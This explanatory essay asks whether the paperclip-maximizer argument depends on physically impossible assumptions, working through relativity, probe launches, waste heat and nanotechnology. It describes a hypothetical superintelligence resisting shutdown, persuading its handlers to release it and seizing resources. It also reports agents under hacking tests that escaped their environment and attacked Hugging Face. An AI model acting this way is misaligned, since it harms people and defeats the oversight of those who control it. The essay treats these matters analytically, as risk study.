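# Do Physically Implausible Assumptions Undermine the Paperclip Argument About Superintelligence?

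## What does the paperclip argument claim, and where does physics enter?

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, and nobody has built one. Philosophers and AI researchers use the story to argue that one could kill everyone without malice, by diverting the land, energy and materials that people depend on. Because the story ends with paperclip factories spreading through space, critics object that it relies on impossible physics or on devices known only from science fiction. The strength of that objection depends on what the argument claims and which of its steps depend on assumptions about physics.

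### The thought experiment

The standard source is a six-page conference paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) mentions paperclips only twice. The first mention illustrates that artificial minds need not have human motives. Bostrom writes that it seems possible for a superintelligence to have an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and to resist every attempt to change it. The second illustrates what could go wrong if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine sets about turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Neither passage explains how the machine would do this. The paper discusses technology only in a separate list of things that a superintelligence would probably invent.

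On 11 March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, mentioned an intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips. He did so on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, paperclips were chosen because anyone is unlikely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional load compared with curing cancer or winning wars. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a machine whose designers give it some other goal but whose internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to people, rather than a machine given a badly chosen instruction. The wiki's later text accordingly replaces the paperclips with tiny molecular "squiggles". The logic is the same, but making molecule-sized shapes requires much finer manufacturing than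 bending wire.

In an older version of the argument, without paperclips, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* attributes the idea only "possibly" to Minsky, and in its version the machine consumes the whole solar system. Longterm Wiki reproduces a recollection by Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, of a conversation in about 1990 in which Minsky called converting the resources of the universe into computers a potential subgoal of a machine. The extent of the damage varies between these tellings, but in each the machine takes resources to gain computing power. Minsky's machine also has a respectable task with a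 definite end, so the story doesn't depend on the goal being as silly as making paperclips.

Bostrom offers the paperclip scenario as an illustration, not a prediction. He said his 2003 paper could offer a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. In a 2014 interview with Miles for *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he called the story an analogy that "extends to any AI", meaning that the machine would act without regard for human welfare. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), an account of a call with him, has the same remark about the goal, "It could be anything." He did take the general danger seriously, and Miles reports that he thought a catastrophe more likely than a good outcome as things stood.

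### The argument in numbered steps

Without its scenery, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including one as arbitrary as making paperclips.
2. More matter, more energy and less interference from others help to achieve almost any open-ended goal.
3. A superintelligence could overcome human resistance.
4. Therefore a superintelligence with an arbitrary open-ended goal would take what people need to live.

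The conclusion is about what a machine with such a goal would do if someone built it, and leaves open how likely anyone is to build it.

Premise 1 is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims, with some caveats, that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants. The thesis concerns possible minds and assumes no particular machinery. However, one of the paper's examples includes a physical limit, because the machine's goal is to maximize the paperclips in its "future lightcone", the region of space and time it can affect without exceeding the speed of light.

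Premise 2 is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the same paper sets out: agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Critics dispute it on grounds that have little to do with physics. Its logic is easiest to see in an exact definition of the machine. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines an agent that always chooses the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips, and gives it a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that counts each paperclip for as long as it lasts. If *n* paperclips last *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ seconds, the score is proportional to

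*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ.

The score has no upper limit. The billionth paperclip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long, so the machine never has enough steel. If anything, known physics supports this premise, because a machine can't create matter or energy from nothing and has to get any more it needs from somewhere else.

Miles asked Bostrom whether a modest goal, such as making 100 paperclips a day for ten days and no more, would avoid the problem. Bostrom answered that the machine would then try to maximize the probability of having made exactly that number. It would still have a reason to remove the people who might switch it off, and once it had made its 1,000 paperclips it could keep counting them, perhaps with a counting apparatus the size of a planet. This reply widens the premise to goals that are not open-ended, but it also assumes that the machine will spend any amount of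 effort on a minute gain in certainty, since a machine that stopped at 99.9 per cent would not need such an apparatus.

Technology enters the argument at premise 3. Bostrom's 2003 paper bases this premise on the machine's superior planning and the inventions it could make. The machine could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference, and even on an isolated computer with only a text channel, it might persuade its handlers to let it out. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom argues that a capable agent would foresee an attempt to switch it off. He doubts that the other great apes would fare much better against humans if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck. None of this needs new physics, but the 2003 paper's list of likely inventions also includes weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". Bostrom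 expects these to come from mature molecular manufacturing, which nobody has. The paper doesn't specify how much the premise depends on persuasion and planning, and how much on such weapons.

Some objections to the argument concern neither physics nor technology. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, for example, the economist Joshua Gans treats loss of control over an AI as an economic question. He concludes that a paperclip apocalypse requires important further assumptions and is less likely than non-economists believe.

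### Three conclusions of different strength

Step 4 is vaguer than it looks. "Takes what people need" could describe a famine or the end of the galaxy, and the published versions slide between such outcomes. It helps to separate three conclusions:

- (A) People lose control of the resources they live on.
- (B) The machine physically converts the Earth.
- (C) The machine converts much of the reachable universe, meaning the region that a probe leaving Earth below light speed could ever reach as space expands.

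As Bostrom orders the story, C includes B and B includes A. A is therefore at least as probable as B or C, and an objection that refutes C may not refute A.

Conclusion A requires very little engineering from the machine. Miles quotes a comparison from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 but only 2 million by the early 1950s, because cars and tractors had taken over their work and owners sold many of them to meatpackers. Bostrom also described to Miles a future with many competing AI systems, in which digital minds multiply so fast that wages fall below what a human body needs, and people most likely die out. Neither case involves a single machine with a single goal, so neither proves the paperclip argument, but they do show that A could come about through markets and ownership without the planet being taken apart.

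B is a claim about how much matter the machine would convert. Taken literally, "all of earth" includes the mantle and the core, and people would be dead long before a machine got that far, since they depend on a thin layer of soil, water and air at the surface. Someone who argues that the machine would cause human extinction can therefore give up most of B without weakening the argument. How much of the planet a machine could process is a question for engineering and thermodynamics.

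The wording of C has varied more than that of B. The 2003 phrase "increasing portions of space" might cover no more than the neighbourhood of the Sun. *Superintelligence* refers instead to increasingly large chunks of the observable universe, and estimates how many stars a spreading civilization could reach. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* quotes Bostrom telling an audience in Santa Fe about a "bubble of paper clips spreading through the universe". In popular retellings, such as the video game *Universal Paperclips*, the machine consumes all the matter there is. That is a much stronger claim than a bubble growing at a finite speed from where it started, and critics who find the story physically absurd often have the stronger version in mind.

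Distance also raises the question of whether the parts of a machine spread over many stars would keep the same goal. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, argued on a mailing list that the distant parts would not conflict, because the target stays constant and only the aim changes as they learn. His correspondent Keith Henson was not convinced. He suggested that a machine that began to think about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, start making report covers and eventually reconsider whether to fasten papers together at all. Their disagreement is about whether goals stay stable, but it arises only because C puts the parts so far apart.

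### Three classes of physical assumption

Critics who call the story physically implausible can mean different things. An assumption may contradict well-tested laws of physics, such as the rule that no matter or signal can travel faster than light. The standard example is a faster-than-light starship, and a conclusion that depends on one fails unless those laws are wrong. Bostrom's 2003 paper contains no such ship or signal.

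Other assumptions describe things that known physics permits but nobody has built. The paper names one of them, the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to place atoms and molecules precisely, belongs in this group if its advocates are right about the chemistry. Superintelligence is also in this group, and A, B and C all depend on it. A critic who rejected every unbuilt technology on principle would therefore reject the argument at its first step, before considering starships or nanomachines.

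The remaining assumptions concern things that people or machines have already done. Miners dig iron ore, mills draw steel into wire, rockets leave the Earth, and anyone with spare hardware can copy a program at almost no cost. Software has also begun to take computing resources that nobody gave it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents being tested on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said afterwards that the agents had worked hard to get themselves better internet infrastructure as a generally useful capability. The episode bears on premise 2, but only on a small scale, because the agents were nowhere near superintelligent and the resources were servers and network connections.

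One item in the 2003 paper fits none of these classes. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop, beyond the technologies he lists, many others "of which we are as yet clueless", and nobody can check an unknown technology against the laws of physics. Optimists have also appealed to unknown physics, to argue that people would be safe. In 1999, before the paperclip example, Billy Brown argued on a mailing list that a machine that improved itself fast enough would move from nanotechnology to something more exotic, perhaps "femtotechnology" or "reality engineering", and would then hardly care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) replied "Why not?" in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*.

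### The objection and the reply

The strongest form of the objection is that the paperclip argument depends on its exotic technology. The story is frightening because the machine seems unstoppable, which it does because the author has given it powers that physics forbids or that no one has shown to be feasible. Without them, the machine has to dig mines, run power stations and ship steel, slowly and in plain view, with equipment that people own and can shut down. We can learn nothing about the actual world from a conclusion that follows only from such powers, and writers who are careless about physics give readers a reason to doubt their other claims. In a similar spirit, the philosopher Luciano Floridi urges people in *Should we be afraid of AI?* to "stop worrying about sci-fi scenarios" and turn to the problems that AI actually poses.

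Defenders reply that the objection mistakes the illustration for the argument. The numbered premises don't mention starships or nanomachines, only a goal that leaves people out, a use for more resources, and an advantage in ability. They argue that a machine with all of these would take what it needed by whatever means physics allows. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports that Bostrom devised the story to expose flaws in how people picture superintelligence, above all the habit of imagining it as a very clever human. On this view, a reader who removes every impossible device from the story still has to say which premise is false.

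## Does the argument need faster-than-light travel?

The paperclip argument would fail if it depended on faster-than-light travel, but the most detailed calculations of how far a machine could spread through space assume that such travel is impossible.

### What the texts assume

In *Superintelligence* (pp. 122–3), Bostrom estimates how much a technologically mature civilization could acquire by sending out von Neumann probes. At 50 per cent of the speed of light, the probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of space carried the rest out of range. At 99 per cent, they could reach about 2 × 10²⁰. His figures assume that faster-than-light travel is impossible and that the expansion of space is accelerating, which is why he considers them close to the upper limit.

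Other estimates are of similar size. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Cosmic endowment*, estimates that probes from Earth could reach about 4 × 10²⁰ stars. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, cites Bostrom's estimate that at least 10³⁵ human lives could exist within known physical limits. Bostrom's assumptions allow about 10¹⁵ lives per star, so his estimate implies about 10²⁰ stars.

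*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a study of how fast a civilization could settle the universe, assumes that nothing can travel faster than light. Sandberg explains that without this limit the phrase "as early as possible" has no clear meaning, because faster-than-light travel would also allow time travel.

Some forum speculation involves paperclip maximizers that travel faster than light. *FTL travel summary*, an unfinished post, suggests that a paperclip maximizer would want such travel so that it could reach as much of the universe as possible in a short time. The author thinks the evidence indicates that such travel is impossible, though nobody can entirely rule it out. The post doesn't claim that the machine would need faster-than-light travel to be dangerous.

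### Why relativity forbids it

One obstacle is energy. In special relativity, accelerating an object of mass *m* to speed *v* takes a kinetic energy of

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the energy is about 0.15 *mc*². It rises to 6.1 *mc*² at 99 per cent and 21 *mc*² at 99.9 per cent, and it grows without bound as *v* approaches *c*. No finite supply of energy can bring an object with mass up to the speed of light, let alone past it.

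The other obstacle is that faster-than-light signals could let an effect come before its cause. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two events came first if the events are too far apart for light to have passed between them. If nothing outruns light, this creates no contradiction, because neither event can have caused the other. A faster-than-light signal could link them. Suppose that Earth sends a message at twice the speed of light to a ship that is moving away at 90 per cent of light speed. By Earth's measurements, the message catches the ship after one year, at a distance of two light years. The crew replies at once, and the reply travels at twice the speed of light relative to the ship. According to the formulas of special relativity, it reaches Earth about five months before Earth sent the original message, so Earth could then decide not to send it.

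The physicist Matt Strassler explains that the light-speed limit belongs to the structure of space and time, so even infinitely powerful technology could not beat it (2024, *Answers to Two Cosmic Questions From A Reader*). He concedes that general relativity can't be exactly right, since it conflicts with quantum physics, and that the limit might not apply in the usual way under some extreme conditions. But he calls any violation that would help us cross the cosmos "a very, very long shot". One of his reasons is that such conditions would probably kill human travellers, which matters less if the traveller is a machine. However, he expects that an attempt to send even a message would fail, and a machine would have to send at least a message to build factories in another galaxy.

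### Warp drives and wormholes

General relativity seems to leave a loophole, because it limits how fast an object can move through the space around it but not how fast space itself can stretch. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble in which space contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it, so that the ship would arrive sooner than light taking the ordinary route. The bubble requires negative energy density, which means less energy than empty space has. Quantum physics allows this in tiny amounts, but nobody knows how to collect large amounts. A wormhole, a tunnel joining two distant places, would also need negative energy to stay open.

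Commenters on *FTL travel summary* also argue that the inside of a warp bubble has no causal contact with the outside, so a pilot could not start or stop it. One adds, from memory and without a reference, that disturbances of space spread no faster than light, so a ship could beat light only within the region that light from the drive's creation had already reached. If that is right, a warp drive might shorten later journeys, but it wouldn't take a machine to any galaxy that light could not reach.

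Recent research has not found a way to travel faster than light. In 2021 the physicist Erik Lentz proposed a faster-than-light bubble that uses only positive energy. Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser replied that warp drives of this general kind still need energy that is negative for some observers, even if it is positive for others. In 2024 Jared Fuchs and colleagues published a design for a bubble that meets all the standard energy conditions, but it travels at a constant speed below that of light.

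### Launching probes below the speed of light

Without a warp drive, a machine would have to send ordinary matter through ordinary space. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to do this between galaxies. They wanted to know why no aliens have reached us, and they imagined humans as the senders, but the calculation applies to any sender that controls enough of the solar system. It assumes that engineers can eventually reproduce anything that happens in nature and that machines can take over any task that can be performed.

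The energy comes from the Sun. The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power the mining of the planet. The mined material becomes solar collectors in orbit, which power more mining. Because each round of collectors provides the power to build a larger one, Mercury is gone after about 31 years and a swarm of collectors surrounds the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power.

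The payload is a replicator, the part of a von Neumann probe that copies itself on arrival. They settle on a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Nobody has built anything like it, so they point to the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and still assemble a large structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is a 500-ton replicator, based on a detailed design from 1980.

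Electromagnetic guns or lasers launch the probes, so each probe needs fuel only for braking. To lose a speed *v*, a rocket that delivers a mass *m*₁ must start braking with a mass of

*m*₀ = *m*₁ exp[(*c*/*u*) artanh(*v*/*c*)],

where *u* is the effective speed of its exhaust. The exponential makes the choice of engine decisive. A fission rocket, with an exhaust speed of about 4 per cent of *c*, can stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light if the whole probe weighs about 35 tonnes. To stop from 99 per cent, the same kind of probe would have to weigh more than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each speed with a different engine.

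Dust is the other danger, because at 99 per cent of light speed a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They allow for this by assuming 40 probes per galaxy at that speed, and two at the lower speeds.

| Launch speed | Braking engine | Mass of each probe | Maximum distance | Galaxies reached | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of *c* | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
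| 80% of *c* | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of *c* | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title refer to the fusion case. With 500-ton replicators, the launches would use about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is still very little time on a cosmic scale. Dividing Bostrom's star counts by the table's galaxy counts gives about 50 billion stars per galaxy at both 50 and 99 per cent of light speed, so the two sets of figures are consistent.

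The calculation shows that known physical laws permit intergalactic conversion, but it is much less certain that anyone could build the equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable part of the design. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours. The machine could then convert only a few dozen galaxies, not much of the reachable universe as in Conclusion C.

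### How much of the universe is within reach

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving Earth now can never reach most of the observable universe. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that such a signal could reach the "affectable universe". It extends to galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away, while the observable universe extends to 46.4 billion. The affectable universe therefore has (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5 per cent, of the observable universe's volume, and Ord puts the number of galaxies in it at about 20 billion. Retellings in which the machine consumes all matter need faster-than-light travel or some other break with known physics, but Bostrom's versions don't.

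Below the speed of light, the reachable volume shrinks with the cube of the speed. Probes travelling at a steady 10 per cent of *c* could reach a thousandth of the affectable universe, which is still about 20 million galaxies. At a steady 50 per cent they could reach an eighth, a much larger share than in the table, where the probes are launched once and then coast, losing speed as space expands. Sandberg reports that probes launched at half the speed of light would get 86 per cent farther if they stopped every billion years and accelerated again. According to Ord, a civilization that travels slower than about 0.2 per cent of *c* may be confined to the Milky Way.

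The machine would have little reason to hurry. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, but by waiting a million years it would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies now within reach. Ord's figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. He warns that this is not settled and that the limits might not hold under a different model.

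None of these numbers affects conclusion A, in which people lose control of the resources they live on, or conclusion B, the physical conversion of the Earth. Farmland, reservoirs and power stations are all on one planet, and light crosses the Earth's diameter in less than a twentieth of a second. Even a machine that could travel no faster than a cargo ship could take what people need if it could overcome their resistance.

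C does change, mainly in extent. On Bostrom's figures, it covers 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 per cent. With unrestricted faster-than-light travel, the only limit would be the size of the whole universe, which nobody knows. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, cites a lower bound of about 7.7 times the volume of the observable universe. The bound is 251 Hubble volumes, misreported in *FTL travel summary* as 251 observable universes. On that figure, faster-than-light travel would put at least 170 times as much matter within reach as travel at the speed of light, though the difference would not matter to people whose planet is among the first destroyed.

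The light-speed limit also restricts communication between the parts of the machine. A probe that travels more than half the radius of the affectable universe, about 8 billion light years, can never send a message home. C would then describe many isolated factories rather than one coordinated machine. A goal of maximizing paperclips doesn't require contact, since a paperclip counts wherever it is. But no part of the machine could correct a distant part whose goal had drifted, so the stability of goals, which Yudkowsky and Henson disagreed about, matters more.

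### The silent sky

If one machine could convert millions of galaxies, we might expect some other civilization's machine to have done so already, but astronomers see no sign of this. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the vast number of places where intelligent life could have arisen and the lack of evidence for it.

Armstrong and Sandberg make the puzzle harder by also calculating how many galaxies could have sent probes that reached us by now. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies, and probes launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light could have come from 388 million. There has been plenty of time, since by one estimate they cite, three quarters of the stars in the Milky Way that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. Their calculation therefore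 makes C look feasible but also provides the best evidence against it.

The silence is much weaker evidence about A and B, because a machine that destroyed its makers and never left home would leave nothing visible from here. But runaway maximizers are a poor explanation of the silence, because a machine that wiped out its makers and then spread would itself be visible. According to Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013), Bostrom's view is that some filter seems to keep civilizations from filling the galaxy, and that it could lie in our past or in our future. If the filter is an early one, such as the difficulty of life starting, C remains possible and nobody nearby has been in a position to attempt it. If it is a ceiling on technology, so that no probe can survive the journey or copy itself on arrival, C fails. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that such a ceiling might exist, but note that it would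 have to apply to every technology invented by any species.

The simplest reply to the objection is that intelligent life is rare. Some civilization has to be the first in its region, and it may be ours. If the reply has to cover millions of galaxies, intelligent life must be many orders of magnitude less likely than the silence of the Milky Way alone would require. But nobody knows how likely life is to begin on a suitable planet, so the reply can't be dismissed just because it requires a tiny probability.

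Distance is a weaker explanation for why no probes have reached us. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only galaxies from which probes could already have arrived, so distance doesn't explain why none have. It does limit what we can expect from other galaxies. More than 95 per cent of the galaxies we can observe are so far away that nothing leaving them now could ever reach us, and we see the most distant ones as they were billions of years ago.

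A third reply appeals to expansion near the speed of light. If a front of probes starts at distance *d* and moves at speed *v*, its light arrives before it by

*d*/*v* − *d*/*c*,

ignoring the expansion of space. For a starting point 100 million light years away, the warning lasts 100 million years at half the speed of light, about a million years at 99 per cent and only 100,000 years at 99.9 per cent. Observers like us can also exist only in places that no front has reached. Most of them would therefore see an empty sky, even if several fronts were on their way. This explains why we don't see a front approaching, but not why none arrived during the billions of years before there was anyone here to look.

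Robin Hanson and colleagues developed a model along these lines in 2021, in which fast-expanding civilizations exist but have not reached us yet. They infer the speed of expansion partly from our not seeing any such civilizations, and estimate that each will control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before it meets its neighbours. If they are right, other civilizations would limit C long before the speed of light did.

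Faster-than-light travel would make the silence much harder to explain, because probes could reach us from anywhere in the universe. With the density of galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg use and the lower bound on the size of the universe given above, the number of possible starting points rises from 388 million to at least 1.3 trillion, more than 3,000 times as many. Civilizations that send probes would have to be correspondingly rarer. We shouldn't expect to see a front coming if it outran its own light, but it would be even stranger that none had already arrived. And since faster-than-light signals could travel into the past, even civilizations that don't exist yet could have reached us. The silence is therefore some evidence that such travel is impossible. Adding it to the paperclip story would not support A or B, and would make C harder to reconcile with what astronomers observe.

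## How much could be converted under known physics?

A machine that couldn't travel faster than light would have to start with the matter and energy near Earth. Under known physics, it could take the whole Earth apart only if it controlled a large share of the Sun's energy output. It could make the surface unlivable with less than a billionth of that output.

### Taking the Earth apart

Gravity holds the planet together, so a machine that wanted to use all of it would have to lift each layer away from everything beneath. For a sphere of uniform density, the minimum energy this takes is

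*E* = 3*GM*²/5*R*,

where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant, *M* the mass and *R* the radius. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, uses a radius of 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and a mean density of 5,522 kilograms per cubic metre, which imply a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. The energy then comes to 2.2 × 10³² joules. The true figure is about a tenth higher, because the core is denser than the rest.

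This is only about 37 megajoules per kilogram, roughly what a kilogram of fat releases when it burns, but the total mass is the difficulty. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun as about 1,370 watts per square metre. Over a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit, that adds up to 3.9 × 10²⁶ watts, the Sun's whole output. The same book estimates the sunlight reaching the Earth and the energy people used in 1998.

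| Source of power | Watts | Time to take the Earth apart |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use in 1998 | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 590 billion years |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.75 × 10¹⁷ | 40 million years |
| A third of the Sun's output | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3 weeks |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1 week |

Armstrong and Sandberg expect a swarm of collectors built from Mercury to capture a third of the Sun's output. Conclusion B, the physical conversion of the Earth, is therefore literally possible, but only for a machine that has already done engineering on the scale of the solar system. Using only the upper crust would take far less energy. Lifting a kilogram of rock from a depth of 25 kilometres takes about a quarter of a megajoule, less than a hundredth of the average energy per kilogram needed to take apart the whole planet.

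### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machinery uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, which averages 240 watts per square metre over the whole surface. To radiate the same amount, it needs an effective temperature of

*T* = (240/*σ*)^(1/4) ≈ 255 K,

where *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. That is −18 °C. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer, because greenhouse gases trap heat on its way out.

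If machines released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much as it does now, and its effective temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, to 303 K. If greenhouse gases still added 33 degrees, the surface would average about 63 °C, and the extra water vapour would make it hotter still. The machines would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 10,000 times what people used in 1998. With that much power, they would take almost 60 million years to dismantle the planet, so the heat would kill everyone before the machines had made any visible progress.

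Steady growth can multiply energy use by 10,000 within centuries. Vinding's *The future of growth* (2017) describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, the heat would match absorbed sunlight in about 400 years. Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) estimates that, with growth of 1 per cent a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would increase it 10,000-fold in about 13 years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) places its "Kelvin limit" later, when waste heat brings the surface to the boiling point of water, and argues that efficiency can't remove the limit. A more efficient machine could make more paperclips per joule, but each joule would still turn into heat.

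The machine could limit warming by using sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but it would then have to cover farmland with solar panels. There would still be some warming, since a planet that reflected no sunlight would have an effective temperature of 279 K. The machine could instead move its industry into space, but its solar collectors could then block the sunlight that people need. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a swarm of collectors could leave a gap for us and lose almost no energy, but a machine that valued only paperclips would have no reason to give up even that much.

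### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

Large machines of familiar kinds could in principle do everything described so far. But many versions of the story rely on molecular nanotechnology, which Drexler popularized in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed machines that would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen points. He warned that if such machines could copy themselves in the wild, tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Others called this the grey goo problem.

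Drexler's later designs include a manipulator arm of 4 million atoms that would perform about a million placements a second. He calculated that a complete manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Such a system need not be able to operate in the wild. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research effort led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, described a desktop factory that would take in simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, need electric power and cooling, and stop if someone cut off its supplies.

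The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2001 he argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so a machine that controlled it would need many fingers, which would not fit into the space because they are made of atoms themselves. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers. He added that a lone assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon, so molecular assembly would produce almost nothing without self-replication.

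Drexler replied in a published exchange in 2003 that his designs have no such fingers. A tool would bring one reactive group to one place, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction, much as they do in an enzyme. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. But Drexler's machines were supposed to work dry. *grey goo is unlikely*, a forum essay, mentions the complaint that Smalley had made up an unworkable approach and argued against that. The complaint is fair about the fingers. Smalley's point about stickiness is harder to dismiss, because a tool that holds a molecule firmly enough to carry it also has to release it.

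### How fast could replicators eat the biosphere?

In his 2000 paper, Freitas assumed that self-replicating nanomachines work and asked what would limit them. He estimated that the simplest one able to digest all kinds of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants would convert the biosphere in about two hours. They would also have to spread, which at wind speed would take about a month from one starting point or six hours from 10,000.

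Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. If the Earth is to stay at or below a temperature *T*, the final doubling of the replicators must take at least

*t* = *E*/(4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *P*),

where *E* is the heat released in that doubling, *ε* measures how well the surface radiates and *P* is the power of the absorbed sunlight. If the replicators held the warming to about 4 °C, the conversion would take around 20 months. If they let the surface reach the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take less than two weeks. A process that released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram could finish it in about 20 minutes without boiling the oceans, but Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

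A shortage of materials could slow the replicators further. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a machine made largely of something rare would struggle to find more of it outside controlled surroundings, much as a lack of iron often limits algae growth. In the designs that Freitas examined, the scarcest ingredient was sulphur, and its scarcity could make copying take up to 41 times as long.

Freitas concluded that a vigilant civilization could detect runaway replicators early and stop them. Peter McCluskey replied that killing living things takes much less energy than converting them. A replicator might turn 10 per cent of the local biomass into copies of itself and store the other 90 per cent, so the destruction would spread about ten times as fast as the heat calculation suggests. Freitas also considered it highly unlikely that such replicators would arise by accident. His judgement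 is reassuring about laboratory mistakes, but the machine in the paperclip argument would design replicators on purpose and could plan for people's defences.

Even if the replicators worked perfectly, they would convert very little of the planet. Living matter makes up less than a billionth of the Earth's mass. Rock contains very little usable energy, and by Freitas's figures its natural radioactivity supplies hundreds of billions of times less power than his replicators would need. He also estimated that the Earth becomes too hot for them at a depth of about 120 kilometres, which would leave about 95 per cent of its volume out of reach. Grey goo would bring about conclusion A, in which people lose the resources they live on, and would kill everyone, but it would bring about very little of B.

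### "Diamondoid bacteria"

More recently the dispute has centred on "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's phrase for tiny self-replicating machines made of diamond-like material. He uses them as a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could build. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) did not find the phrase in the scientific literature. The nearest research topic was diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond-like structures by pressing molecules together. The Nanofactory Collaboration had pursued this research and had hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030.

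titotal, a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale systems, went through one of the collaboration's papers in detail. Its proposed tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bonds them to it and pulls away. The trouble comes at the last step, because it takes less energy for the tool to rip the pair off again than to leave it behind. In the paper's simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked reliably, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also showed that two loaded tools could fuse if they met.

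The only experimental team in the collaboration, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image that the team could not have told whether a placement had worked. titotal estimated that at the current pace nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all, and doubted that AI would speed up progress much in the following decade. Accurate simulations can take weeks even on a supercomputer, and someone still has to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong.

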